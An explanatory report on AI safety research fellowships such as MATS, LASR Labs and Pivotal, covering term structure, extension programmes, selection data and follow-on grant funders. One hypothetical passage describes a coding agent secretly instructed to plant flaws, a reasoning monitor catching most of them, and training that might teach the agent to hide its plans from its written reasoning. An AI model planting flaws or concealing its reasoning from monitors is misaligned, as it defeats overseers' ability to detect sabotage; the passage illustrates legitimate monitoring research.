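# Fellowship extensions and follow-on grants in AI safety, and whether they make up for short research terms

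## What problem are fellowship extensions meant to solve?

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including systems more capable than today's. Many people enter the field through a research fellowship, a full-time programme of roughly three months in which a newcomer does a project with an experienced researcher as mentor. The best known is MATS (now short for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), which runs in Berkeley and London. The many others include LASR Labs and Pivotal, both in London. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* gives Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish such programmes in 2026.

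Besides a mentor, a fellow gets money to live on, money for experiments and a cohort of peers. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows in the term starting on 19 January 2027 will get $1,600 a week for twelve forty-hour weeks, and at least one hour a week with their mentor. MATS also provides housing, travel, weekday meals and, on its technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for compute (rented processor time). A research manager, who works for the programme rather than the mentor, helps the fellow plan, prioritise and finish their work. Pay varies widely at other programmes. LASR Labs pays £15,000 for thirteen weeks, Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* offers £6,000 to £8,000, and CBAI pays $8,000 for ten weeks.

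The cohort can be large. MATS's *Summer 2026* put that term at 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The cohort also helps the research directly. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, Kane (2026), a fellow in the January-to-March term, writes that casual talk over dinner saved him from two dead ends, because he learned that other people were already pursuing the same ideas.

### A main term, week by week

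The main term is the fixed period that every fellow serves. MATS says the cohort that finished on 4 December 2026 had a main term of ten weeks, and the next will have twelve.

Fellows spend most of the first week choosing a project. MATS divides its fellows into streams, each with one research agenda and one or more mentors. In the stream that Anthropic's researchers run, dozens of people pitch projects at an opening session. Fellows then have about a week to try some of them out, and MATS assigns projects starting in week two. A stream on the theory of trustworthy AI aims to settle each topic by week two, while in a cybersecurity stream the mentors set the direction and fellows choose the tactics.

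Fellows spend the next few weeks partly doing research and partly learning how to do it. MATS (2026) describes them as rethinking their first idea and working out what good progress looks like when nobody has set the problem. Kane also had practical skills to learn. He had never used a GPU, the type of processor that runs AI experiments, and rebuilt his set-up several times. MATS (2025) planned seminars and workshops two or three times a week for the summer 2025 term.

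Fellows write a Research Plan halfway through the program, in week five or six, containing a threat model (how AI might concretely cause harm), a theory of change (how the research would make that harm less likely), and a plan for the project itself. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that ten former fellows graded the plans against a rubric, with a median score of 76 out of 100. Many fellows then reused parts of their plans in grant applications. Most fellows have already been working on the project for a month when they write the plan, so it is as much a description of work under way as a choice between possible projects.

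Fellows run most of their experiments in the second half, on a weekly cycle. Kane's team met its mentors every Thursday, presented the week's results for just under an hour and agreed on what to try next. At these meetings he sometimes learned that he had spent a full day on something that could never have worked. MATS holds a symposium in the final week, where each fellow presents a poster to other researchers. The 2025 rules set ten minutes for each presentation.

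How much time does this leave? The answer depends heavily on how long the choice of project takes.

| Main term | Weeks in total | Weeks spent choosing or narrowing | Weeks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Anthropic stream, autumn 2026 | 10 | about 1 | about 9 |
| MATS, Kane's team, early 2026 | 12 | about 5 | about 7 |
| LASR Labs, early 2027 | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| Pivotal, one law and policy fellow | 9 | about 3 | about 6 |

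The Pivotal row comes from *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*, which describes three weeks spent narrowing a question about the legal liability of AI companies, three on drafts and three on a final sprint. Kane's row is unusual for MATS, where he thinks most teams look at one or two projects for up to two weeks before starting work.

The time in the last column also has to cover the Research Plan, the write-up and the poster. If those take two weeks in total, which is a guess and probably an underestimate, a ten-week term in the Anthropic stream has about seven weeks of experiments, or 280 hours at the official forty a week. Many fellows work more than that. Kane thought ten to twelve hours a day was normal, though other fellows later told him that he had worked longer than average. But longer days don't add mentor meetings, and with one a week, an experienced person has seven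 chances to notice that the last batch of experiments was misconceived.

Money can make up for some of the missing time. Kane found that he could run 32 GPUs for half an hour instead of two GPUs for eight hours, which costs the same in processor time and gives the result sixteen times sooner. This works when the runs are independent, but helps much less when the fellow has to understand one result before designing the next experiment. AI coding assistants had a similar limit, at least with the models of early 2026. Kane could supervise two of them on separate experiments, but when he tried four at once, every experiment had a serious logical flaw.

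One MATS stream deals with the shortage of time by having candidates explore before the main term. According to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), about 32 candidates would spend five weeks exploring online, and only some of them would go on to the full programme. In the winter of 2023-24, pairs of fellows who got through an earlier version of this trial continued the projects they had begun in it, so they had already chosen a project when the main term started.

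### Why the project fits the term

Programme requirements and advice among fellows both encourage questions that fit into ten weeks. MATS states that projects on its empirical track, its largest, are "scoped to produce concrete artifacts" by the end of the programme, meaning papers, sets of tests, software or technical reports. LASR Labs requires more. Each team of three or four spends a week choosing a project, then must write and submit a paper in the next twelve weeks. Fellows also advise each other to look for quick feedback. The checklist *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* includes whether feedback will arrive within the first week, or even the first day.

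This is sensible advice for beginners, who learn faster from quick results, but it rules out any question that would not produce an informative result until month four.

Career concerns add to the pressure. At the end of the winter 2023-24 term, more than 60% of MATS fellows told Rocket and colleagues that their publication record was an obstacle to a career in the field. Kane, who had no first-author paper at a leading conference when he arrived, advises others in that position to put the project ahead of job applications, because a good paper and a mentor's recommendation will help them more. Someone with no publications and ten weeks has good reason to choose a modest question that will almost certainly yield a paper over a large one that may yield nothing.

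Some fellows do choose a large project. *How (not) to choose a research project*, by Garrett, Chu and Johannes, describes how their team spent its first week at an early MATS term choosing what to work on. They settled on finding a general method for discovering the "True Names" of intuitive concepts, meaning exact mathematical definitions of things people recognise at sight, such as roundness or whether a piece of cloth is in a pile. They hoped to apply the method to concepts like agency and optimisation. That could occupy a research group for years, and the team would probably have had little to show on a poster in week ten.

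A short project can still be important. A fellow's small question may be part of a mentor's larger one. In a MATS stream on monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, all the fellows work on a single project that builds on the previous group's work, so the agenda continues after they leave. A project's importance also depends on more than its size. LASR Labs tells its applicants that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, and this can be true of projects of any length.

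Projects often overrun even when they have been cut to fit the term. The Pivotal fellow finished a paper in nine weeks but reports that most of the others finished theirs afterwards. When MATS surveyed and interviewed fellows who had stayed on after its ten-week term in early 2024, almost all said they had wanted to continue their research. They felt that they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. The sample leaves out anyone who was content with ten weeks, since it included only fellows who had chosen to stay. Still, their complaint is the one that extensions and follow-on grants address most directly.

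### Three ways to get more time

An extension gives fellows more months of funded work in the same programme, and they apply for it during the main term. The MATS extension lasts six to twelve months. Pivotal's lasts up to six, and about 70% of recent Pivotal fellows took one. During an extension, fellows keep a stipend and some contact with their mentor, but they have fewer events and work more independently.

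A follow-on grant is money from an outside funder that lets a former fellow continue doing research after a term ends. Some of these grants are bridge funding, which only covers living costs until the next job, degree or larger grant. MATS (2025) names the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and Manifund among the funders that have paid its former fellows to do independent research. A grant holder doesn't report to a programme, and usually has no office or research manager unless the grant pays for them or someone lends them.

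In a host continuation, the fellow continues the project at the mentor's organisation as an employee, contractor, visitor or unpaid collaborator. According to MATS, fellows in the Anthropic stream often receive funding and mentorship after the term to complete their research project, and this usually results in a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. Many former LASR participants have also kept working with their supervisors.

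### Finishing, growing and changing

Fellows can use extra time for quite different purposes, and telling these apart requires a definition of ambition. Ambition here means how large and uncertain a research question is and how long it takes to answer, not how many papers a fellow produces. A fellow who publishes three tidy papers in a year may have been less ambitious than one who publishes none, but may also have been more useful, because a large question can turn out to be impossible to answer.

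In a hypothetical project, a company has an AI agent write software and worries that the agent might plant a flaw. The agent writes out its reasoning as it works, so a fellow sets up a second, cheaper AI model as a monitor to read that reasoning and flag suspected flaws. During the main term, the fellow tests the monitor on one agent and 200 programming tasks. The agent has secret instructions to plant a flaw in half of the tasks, and the monitor catches 80 of the 100 flaws. By week ten, the fellow has a poster and a rough draft, but has not compared the monitor with a simpler one that reads only the code or checked how often the monitor flags sound code.

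Finishing means completing this first result. The fellow runs the missing comparison, counts the false alarms, repeats the test on fresh tasks and submits the paper. The paper makes the same claim as the poster with much better support, though it may have to weaken that claim. For example, if the simpler monitor catches 79 flaws, reading the reasoning added little.

Growing the project means asking the broader question of whether such monitors still work as agents become more capable, or after developers have trained an agent with a penalty for setting off the alarm, which might teach it to keep its plans out of its written reasoning. To answer this, the fellow would need to use several agents, run training as well as tests, and be willing to find that the method fails where it would matter. The original result becomes the first experiment in a longer study.

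Changing means starting on a different question. Suppose the fellow reads the 20 missed cases and notices that the agent's written reasoning often has little to do with the code it produces. The fellow stops working on the monitor and instead studies when, if ever, written reasoning reflects the computation behind an answer. The new question needs different methods and perhaps a different mentor, and the fellow sets aside most of the draft.

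The distinctions between finishing, growing and changing a project are not perfectly sharp. If the fellow adds a second agent because a reviewer asked for one, the fellow is still finishing, since the paper answers the same question with more evidence. Growing a project raises its ambition by definition and finishing leaves it the same, but changing can raise or lower it. For example, the same fellow could abandon the monitor for a quick set of tests on an unrelated topic and end up with a smaller question than the old one.

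A short term therefore causes two problems. Fellows leave with work unfinished, and they choose small questions in the first place. Any of the three remedies should help with the first by giving fellows more time to finish. The second is harder to solve because the extra months arrive after the fellow has picked a question to fit the term. Kane planned to use his extension to get stronger results into the paper he had already submitted and then to look for a job. Both are reasonable uses of the time, but neither requires a larger question. We therefore need to know how often fellows use the extra time to expand or change their projects, and how often they use it only to finish them.

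## How does the MATS extension work, and how has it changed?

MATS runs the best-known extension. In 2024 it lasted four months, and fellows had to find funding elsewhere. It now lasts six to twelve months, and MATS pays a stipend of $7,680 a month, a fifth more than in the main term.

### From research plan to first day

The first step is the Research Plan that every fellow writes halfway through the main term. In 2023, MATS said it required the plan to give fellows practice in thinking about research strategy, to help decide who gets an extension, and to give fellows material for a grant proposal. One staff member and seven former fellows graded that summer's plans, and the average score was 74 out of 100. Fellows lost most of their points on the threat model and the theory of change, which explains how the research would prevent harm, and did better on the plan for the research itself.

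Some fellows neglected the plan because they didn't intend to apply for an extension, or because they already had funding and assumed the score would hardly matter. Some mentors also told their fellows to put the research first.

The second step is the mentor's endorsement. MATS used to tell applicants that its executives would ask for one and usually deferred to the mentor's judgement. In a summer 2023 MATS survey, mentors rated their enthusiasm for each fellow continuing, and gave 94% of fellows at least 7 out of 10. A formal endorsement may be harder to get than a high survey rating, but if nearly every mentor is in favour, endorsements can't help much in choosing between applicants.

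Relying on mentors also gives fellows a reason to hide their difficulties from the person best placed to help. MATS recognised this in 2023 and let fellows discuss such difficulties with coaches, whom it kept separate from anyone who evaluated the fellows. The research managers who replaced the coaches are less separate. Rocket and colleagues explain that these managers summarise a fellow's progress and problems for the mentor, with the fellow's consent.

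In the third step, people outside the project review the plan. MATS (2025) described this review as double-blind, meaning that reviewers don't know whose plan they are reading and fellows don't know who reviewed it. This is a useful check because mentors may want the project finished for the sake of their own research. The current rules are vaguer. MATS now asks for a strong project and an endorsement, and also considers "other supplementary information". Reviewers still take part, since *Extension Program Manager* (2026), a MATS job advertisement, lists coordinating them among the manager's duties. It does not mention whether they still work blind.

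MATS then decides, and in recent cohorts it has accepted about 80% of extension applicants. According to MATS, the extension typically begins about two weeks after the main term. In 2024, the main term ended on 15 March and the extension started on 1 April. The manager described in the job advertisement also runs selection for "further extensions", so a fellow can receive more than one.

### How well do plan scores predict anything?

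If mentors endorse almost everyone, MATS has to rely heavily on the plan score to tell applicants apart. MATS's unsigned analysis of its own records, *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (SRP and FRP are two names for the Research Plan), tested how well the score does this. For three successive cohorts, it compared each fellow's plan score with the combined ratings from their mentor and with whether the fellow later published anything.

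It used rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put people in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

| Cohort | Fellows compared with mentor ratings | Correlation with mentor ratings | Correlation with having published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024-25 | 72 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Winter 2026 | 86 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

These relationships are weak. If two fellows were picked at random from the winter 2024-25 cohort, the one with the better plan would also have the better mentor rating about 58% of the time, assuming both sets of scores follow a bell curve. For the winter 2026 cohort, the figure would be about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

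The apparent decline from cohort to cohort may be chance. With 72 fellows, a measured correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.44. The range for the winter 2026 cohort is about −0.15 to 0.27, so the two overlap heavily. Still, the measured correlation didn't rise, as one might have expected it to, since fellows had more reason to take the plan seriously once MATS stopped asking for outside funding.

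The analysis describes the correlations with publications as "modest but generally positive", which overstates them, since all three are indistinguishable from zero. But they are weak evidence against the plans, at least for the latest cohort, because few fellows could have published a paper in the six weeks between that cohort's symposium on 28 March (MATS, 2026) and the analysis on 10 May 2026.

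#### Can the analysis be trusted?

The analysis has no named author. It is one of 31 on a separate website, and according to the overview, MATS (2026), they were meant to help design selection for the autumn 2026 cohort. They use anonymized data from applications, mentor evaluations, plan reviews and publication records, which only MATS or someone working with it would have. The analysis also has plan scores and publication records for 87 fellows, which matches the number MATS reported elsewhere for winter 2026.

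The data are probably genuine, but the analysis is best read as an internal working document. The overview lists software bugs found during the analysis, and notes like "saved to project memory" suggest that an AI coding assistant did some of the work. The overview also warns against relying heavily on any single cohort. The main result is still fairly reliable, because the correlation is weak in all three cohorts.

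#### What should MATS do with the scores?

The weak correlation with mentor ratings is limited evidence against the reviewers' judgment, because the ratings are not a reliable measure of a fellow's work. MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports a halo effect: mentors who rate a fellow highly on one quality tend to rate them highly on all of them, and a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation. Mentors also have different standards, so one mentor's 7 may mean the same as another's 9. Both problems would weaken the correlation even if the reviewers were judging well, although it would take a lot of noise to reduce a strong relationship to 0.06.

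Another possibility is that reviewers and mentors judge different things. Reviewers score a plan that is partly about how the project would reduce the risks from AI, while mentors mostly see how well the fellow carries it out. A fellow who runs excellent experiments on an unimportant question would then get a high rating from the mentor and a low score for the plan. In that case the disagreement is useful, because reviewers are catching something that mentors miss. Alternatively, reviewers may be rewarding good writing. The analysis can't distinguish between these explanations, because it has no separate measure of how important each project was.

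Selecting on plan scores alone would turn away many fellows whom their mentors rate highly. Suppose 100 fellows apply and MATS rejects the 20 with the lowest plan scores. If plan scores were uncorrelated with mentor ratings, about ten of those 20 would be fellows whom mentors had placed in the top half. At a correlation of 0.06 it would be about nine, and at 0.23 about seven.

The analysis recommends keeping the plan as an exercise for fellows, but using mentor ratings to judge how well a fellow has done. This seems right for judging past work, but extension decisions are about future work, and neither measure has been checked against what fellows do with their extra months. MATS could check this by asking reviewers who don't know the plan scores to assess each fellow's work a year later. Counting publications would not be enough, since a fellow with an ambitious project might have none.

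### Who pays

In 2023 and 2024, fellows needed outside funding for an extension, as well as an endorsement and a good plan. The money generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. MATS also treated it as evidence of the research's merit, because an outside funder had looked at the work and thought it worth supporting. But fellows had to apply for it in the middle of a ten-week project. Rocket and colleagues found that funding was more of an obstacle for fellows at the end of the winter 2023-24 term than at the start.

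MATS probably began to pay for extensions as a general rule in 2025. In September 2024, MATS (2024) still listed external funding as a main criterion for a four-month extension due to start in April 2025. The March 2025 call replaced this criterion with the blind review of the plan and lengthened the extension to between six and twelve months. By the summer 2026 call, MATS was describing the extension as "fully-funded".

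In its FAQ for the winter 2026 term, MATS still told fellows to secure their own funding and gave the length of the extension as four to six months, which complicates this account. The FAQ also included dates from the previous summer, so MATS may not have fully updated the page.

Open Philanthropy had already begun to pay for some extensions in bulk. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024) records a grant of $709,567 that October to AI Safety Support, the charity that paid MATS stipends. The grant allowed up to ten mentors and fellows to continue their research, which comes to about $71,000 each if all ten did. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* (2025) records two more grants, made in March 2025 and totaling $2,321,550, for research projects by the winter 2024-25 cohort. The main term ended that month, so some of this money may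 have gone to extensions, but the description of the grants doesn't mention any.

Today MATS arranges a stipend, housing and compute for everyone it accepts. In the autumn 2026 call, MATS listed compute at $8,000 a month. Six months of stipend and compute cost up to $94,080 per fellow, and twelve months cost twice that. For a cohort of 80, six months would cost up to $7.5 million, not including housing, offices and staff.

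Fellows no longer have to spend part of a short main term raising money, which is a clear improvement, but an outside funder no longer judges each project before it continues. The blind review may make up for this, although the reviewers aren't spending their own money and MATS chooses them.

### More fellows stay because more apply

MATS reports the size of its extension both as a share of the fellows who applied and as a share of everyone in the main term. These shares are easy to confuse, so the table lists them separately.

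| Extension | Fellows in the main term | Applied | Continued | Share of applicants | Share of cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 60 | 33 | 25 | 76% | 42% |
| Spring 2024 | 63 | 50 | 36 | 72% | 57% |
| After summer 2025 | 98 | not given | 75 | not given | 77% |
| Recent cohorts, as of 2026 | 87 in winter 2026 | not given | 70 to 80 | about 80% | about 75% |

MATS later gave the autumn 2023 figure as 26, not 25. In its call for the following term, MATS reported that 75 of that summer's 98 researchers were continuing for six months.

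The chance of acceptance has hardly changed in three years, but the share of the cohort that stays has nearly doubled because more fellows apply. Just over half applied in 2023, and almost four in five applied in spring 2024. If MATS also accepted 80% of applicants after summer 2025, the 75 places would mean that about 94 of the 98 fellows applied.

MATS's announcements for 2026 differ slightly on the extension rate. According to the autumn call, over 80% of *fellows* receive an extension, while according to the next call, more than 80% of *applicants* do. Both could be true, since 70 of the 87 fellows from winter 2026 would be just over 80%. But the applicant figure appears on several MATS pages, and MATS may have worded the autumn call loosely.

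The extension has become a normal part of the fellowship. A fellow who completes a twelve-week main term and a six-month extension spends about two-thirds of their time at MATS in the extension. But they choose their project at the start, before they know for certain whether they will get the extension.

### Why London, and how many fellows went there

The London extension predates the current system. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) recorded a $245,000 grant to Conjecture, an AI company in London, for a London extension of MATS's third cohort. By that autumn, extension fellows were working at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety researchers.

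Immigration rules were a large part of the reason. Most fellows spent the main term in Berkeley, and many came from outside the United States. The US visa waiver scheme lets visitors stay for 90 days, which covers a ten-week main term but not four more months. A business visitor's visa allows up to 180 days, which was still too short in 2024, when the main term and extension together ran for 199 days. In London, fellows could get permission for up to six months of independent research.

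London also had the largest community of AI safety researchers outside the San Francisco Bay Area, and fellows who moved there together could stay in touch with their cohort. Some mentors were in Britain or in nearby time zones.

In autumn 2023, 16 of the 25 fellows worked from LISA in London, two from Berkeley and seven remotely. MATS expected 56% of its 36 fellows to be in London the following spring, but later reported that 45% were. Another 45% worked remotely, and 11% were at FAR Labs, a shared office in Berkeley. About 16 fellows were therefore in London for each extension, and most of the growth came from remote work.

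Of the fellows who signed up for a desk in London, 58% worked from LISA regularly, 25% did so less often, and 17% rarely or never came. If those percentages hold for all 16 London fellows, only about nine of the 36 extension fellows worked there regularly. Fellows who worked remotely mostly cited visas and personal reasons. Those who lived in the United States often preferred not to move to Berkeley.

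Longer extensions have weakened the case for spending them in London. Fellows may still be able to stay there for six months as visitors, but not for twelve, and MATS doesn't offer visa support for its London office. It does now provide American J-1 (exchange visitor) visas for the main term. Under its current rules, MATS no longer treats London as the default. It encourages extension fellows to work from Berkeley, London or Washington, and lets them work remotely if their mentor agrees.

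### What the extra months are like

The fullest account of life in the extension is MATS's report on spring 2024. It relies on small surveys, with 16 responses near the end of the extension and 18 about five months later. Most of the first 16 came from fellows at LISA, so that survey provides little evidence about the remote fellows, who were probably the most isolated.

The main change for fellows was less time with their mentors. During the main term that winter, the typical fellow got about two hours a week with a mentor. There is no equivalent figure for the extension, but former fellows advised their successors to expect much less contact and to have a plan in case their mentor was absent.

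Research managers made up for some of this. Their role grew out of a trial during the autumn 2023 extension, when a MATS staff member began meeting weekly with each fellow supervised by Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher. The staff member asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, and whether the fellow needed more compute or had feedback for Perez. Perez received a weekly summary, which he said provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins.

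By spring 2024, MATS offered research management to every extension fellow and had two full-time research managers in London. Fellows found this support more useful than in the main term, largely because they got less help from mentors during the extension. Managers kept them accountable, helped them set priorities and supported them when work went badly. Some also helped refine technical ideas. But inexperienced fellows weren't always sure what to ask for, and managers sometimes missed chances to help. In one case, new fellows were building on the research of a former fellow they didn't know, and an early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

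Fellows also had far more control over their time. All of them mentioned this autonomy, and most were glad to have fewer events and commitments. Many used the freedom to finish their experiments and turn the results into papers. Sara Price, one of the fellows, rated the extension above everything else at MATS because its looser structure left more time for independent exploration and for working with fellows from other streams.

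However, the schedule favoured finishing papers. The extension began on 1 April, and the deadline for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, was 22 May, with a workshop deadline a week later. Research managers concentrated on helping fellows meet these deadlines. Fellows who wanted a conference paper that spring had about seven weeks to complete it, so they had little time for a larger question until June, when less than two months of the extension remained.

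Because of this freedom, some fellows felt isolated, missed the energy of working alongside the rest of the cohort, or struggled with motivation, but nobody dropped out. Former fellows advised newcomers to find collaborators early and to approach people in the office even if it felt awkward.

MATS considered several remedies: opening and closing events, regular meetings where fellows could discuss their research, group discussions for remote fellows, and a clearer explanation of what research managers could do. It also proposed optional milestones tied to conference deadlines. The milestones would give an isolated fellow some structure, but they might also add to the pressure to finish the first paper. Milestones for reviewing whether the research question was still the right one would provide structure without that drawback.

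MATS has since put more staff into the extension. The manager it advertised for in May 2026 would organise workshops, events and milestones for about 80 fellows at a time, help to onboard them and prepare them to leave. MATS also advertised for someone to run its own London office day to day (*Office Manager (London)*, 2026) and for someone to look after fellows' wellbeing and organise community events (*Community Manager (London)*). These posts should help fellows who come to London, but they will do less for those who work remotely, who made up almost half of the extension in 2024.

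## What grants can a fellow get when the term ends?

MATS now pays for its own extension, so follow-on grants matter most to the roughly one in five extension applicants it turns down, to fellows at programmes with no extension, and to anyone whose extension has run out.

All funders use a similar procedure. A fellow applies as an individual, with a short description of the work, a budget and some evidence of past achievements. A grantmaker reads the application, may ask a mentor or an outside expert about it, and decides alone or with colleagues. A successful applicant signs an agreement, gets the money and usually reports back at the end. Funders differ much more in how long they take, how much they pay and what they hope the money will lead to.

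### The Long-Term Future Fund's extension grants

For years the obvious place to apply was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It belonged to EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to EA Funds, the LTFF made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total. It relied largely on part-time managers who spent most of their working week on research, policy or running organisations.

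Its database lists two six-month grants for the MATS extension dated January 2024, one of $52,119 ($8,687 a month) and one of $38,688 ($6,448 a month). The larger went to Aengus Lynch for two projects. Longterm Wiki's *6 months of funding for MATS 5.0 extension* lists them as latent adversarial training (making a model robust by attacking its internal states) and explaining the personas that models adopt. Today's MATS stipend of $7,680 a month falls between the two grants' monthly amounts. But MATS pays for housing and compute separately, while a grant holder might have had to pay for both out of the grant, along with health insurance and taxes.

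Other fellows received much more or much less. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, lists 14 more grants for continuing MATS work where the description makes the grant's length clear. Six of them are below.

| Project | Grant | Months | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing knowledge from language models | $12,000 | 3 | $4,000 |
| How the attention mechanism works | $28,325 | 6 | $4,721 |
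| How values develop in machine learning systems | $17,500 | 3 | $5,833 |
| Whether models recognise their own writing | $34,100 | 4 | $8,525 |
| The inner workings of Mamba, a type of language model | $60,000 | 6 | $10,000 |
| Testing debate as a way to supervise AI | $62,150 | 4 | $15,538 |

The median of the 14 is about $5,800 a month. Some of the spread may come from compute, local living costs or part-time work, which the one-line descriptions don't always include.

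The fund also had a rule of thumb for pay. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, explains in *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) that he started from what a person could earn in industry and took off 30%. He also thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more than employees, because they pay for things an employer would provide. He wanted stipends high enough that talented people wouldn't all leave for industry, but low enough not to attract people who mainly wanted money with little supervision. Ignoring the self-employment adjustment, $5,800 a month corresponds to an industry salary of about $100,000 a year.

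### How the fund judged a fellow

Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund rarely calculated the value of a grant explicitly. In the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one manager guessed that they did so for 5 to 20% of grants. Another described comparing each application with an imaginary grant that only just deserved funding. If the application cost three times as much, he asked himself whether he would rather fund it or three of the imaginary grants.

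When managers disagreed, they voted. They leaned towards funding a project if one of them was very excited and the others were neutral, reasoning that a few great successes would make up for many failures. This should help unusual projects, since an applicant doesn't have to win over every manager.

The managers also judged the person as much as the project. Habryka was not very enthusiastic about the research directions Alexander Turner kept choosing, but he thought Turner's grants were among the fund's best because the work was good and had partly changed his mind. Turner received $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022, and in 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for a full year. By contrast, the 14 MATS grants ran for three to six months. A newcomer with one unfinished project could hardly expect a year of funding, even for a large research question.

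When Gabriel Mukobi asked for help with tuition for a master's degree, the managers compared him with MATS graduates close to the funding bar. They thought he was better than the median graduate at setting his own research direction and motivating himself. They also thought a master's student would have more social support than an independent researcher, though perhaps less relevant mentorship than a fellow in an extension.

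### When the money runs out

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50.0% of those it didn't reject at first sight. The median response time was 29 days.

Suppose a fellow in a ten-week term applies on the Friday of week six, having just finished a Research Plan that can double as a grant proposal. At the fund's median response time of 29 days, the reply comes the day after the stipend ends on the Friday of week ten. The fellow therefore works through the last month without knowing whether there will be an income after it. Half of all applicants waited longer for a reply, and the money comes later than the reply.

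If the reply takes three months, it arrives nine weeks after the stipend ends. At $5,800 a month, the fellow has missed about $12,000 by then. The MATS extension starts about two weeks after the main term, so the fellow would be seven weeks into a four-month extension and living on savings when the reply came, and the application might still be rejected.

Waiting to apply until there is more to show makes the gap longer. A fellow who applies on the last day of the term, with a poster and a draft paper, waits a median of four weeks for a decision, or three months if the grantmaker is slow. Applying in week six shortens the gap, but the grantmaker then has only about a month of research to judge.

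The slow case was realistic in 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund received 90 applications a month early that year, up from 35 in late 2021, while money for this kind of work had become scarcer. On 3 July it had $992,871 in reserve, about what it had been spending in a month. It therefore put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants its managers considered good enough to fund. One applicant, who had applied at the end of April, wrote in the comments that the fund had not answered two emails over four months. A fund manager apologised and said that an explanation had just gone out.

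Grants also became harder to get. Zhang and colleagues report that the fund accepted 19.3% of applications from May 2023 to March 2024, or 23.7% excluding quick rejections. The average payment hardly changed, at about $37,000 in the earlier period and $38,000 in the later one. The fund responded to scarcity by making fewer grants, about 13 a month instead of 20.

Seven of the listed grants for MATS work have award dates in March or April 2024, around the start of that year's spring extension on April 1. The fellows who received the three April grants may have heard informally before the extension began, but they probably had little time to plan around the money.

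### Why the fund closed

The LTFF closed in August 2026. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund's managers had other work they considered more valuable, and that AI safety had gained many other funders since 2017. Another reason, directly relevant to fellows, was that some of the grants the fund's head was most excited about, including grants to individuals, were legally complex for the Centre for Effective Altruism and took disproportionate time. He found himself adjusting which grants he would consider to suit the institution.

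Paying one person for six months can require as much legal work as paying an organisation, so small grants cost a lot to make per dollar granted. A fellowship programme that pays for extensions does this legal work once for a whole cohort.

The managers set aside about $2.8 million of the remaining money for existing applications and similar projects, and about $0.9 million for a successor. They also forwarded live applications to another platform, Lightcone Commons, if the applicants had agreed to share them.

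### Where a fellow can apply now

The successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, with few above $300,000. Individuals can apply at any time, but the fund emphasises new projects and organisations. At launch it had about $1 million, enough for some 26 grants of the LTFF's average size or six of $150,000. It promised quick replies in the long run but warned that they would be slower at first, and it gave no specific response times.

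Lightcone Commons is a platform where several funders consider the same applications (*Lightcone Commons*, Habryka, 2026). It has no budget of its own. Habryka, the former LTFF manager, expected the funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round and similar amounts every three months after that. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and funders choose which evaluators to trust and how much money to give each one to allocate. Evaluators who want to fund the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets.

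Suppose a fellow asks for $60,000. Anna, an evaluator with $2 million to allocate, would fund all of it, while Ben, with $1 million, would stop at $30,000. They split the first $30,000 in proportion to their budgets, so Anna pays $20,000 and Ben $10,000. Anna then pays the other $30,000 alone. Ben's doubts make the grant more expensive for Anna but don't block it. As at the LTFF, having one enthusiastic evaluator matters more to an applicant than having a consensus.

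The drawback is that applicants wait two months after a quarterly deadline for an answer, and should get the money within another month. Someone who just misses a deadline waits about five months for an answer. Habryka proposed that funders give trusted individuals a budget for immediate grants. Such a person could give the fellow $10,000 straight away. If the fellow won $60,000 in the next round, $10,000 of it would refill the budget and the fellow would get the other $50,000. If the fellow was rejected, they would keep the $10,000. This is bridge funding in the strict sense, and it moves the risk of a rejection from the fellow to the funder. Habryka warned that such grants would be limited in the first round, but hoped that most successful applicants would eventually get some money within one or two weeks.

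The quickest regular source is BlueDot, a British organisation that runs courses on AI safety. Its *Rapid Grants* pay up to $20,000, including living costs, and BlueDot decides in about five days. The grants are usually much smaller than the limit. BlueDot has awarded $4.3 million across 1,359 grants, an average of about $3,200, which would replace a $5,800 monthly stipend for about two and a half weeks.

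BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* are larger, at $20,000 to $200,000, and BlueDot decides on applications in about two weeks. It has made 84 of these grants, averaging $63,000, which would cover almost eleven months at $5,800 a month. Applicants need recent work, a budget, milestones and an explanation of how the work could reduce catastrophic risk. BlueDot may consult an expert or a referee, and it interviews selected applicants. Recipients must work full-time on their plan and send weekly updates.

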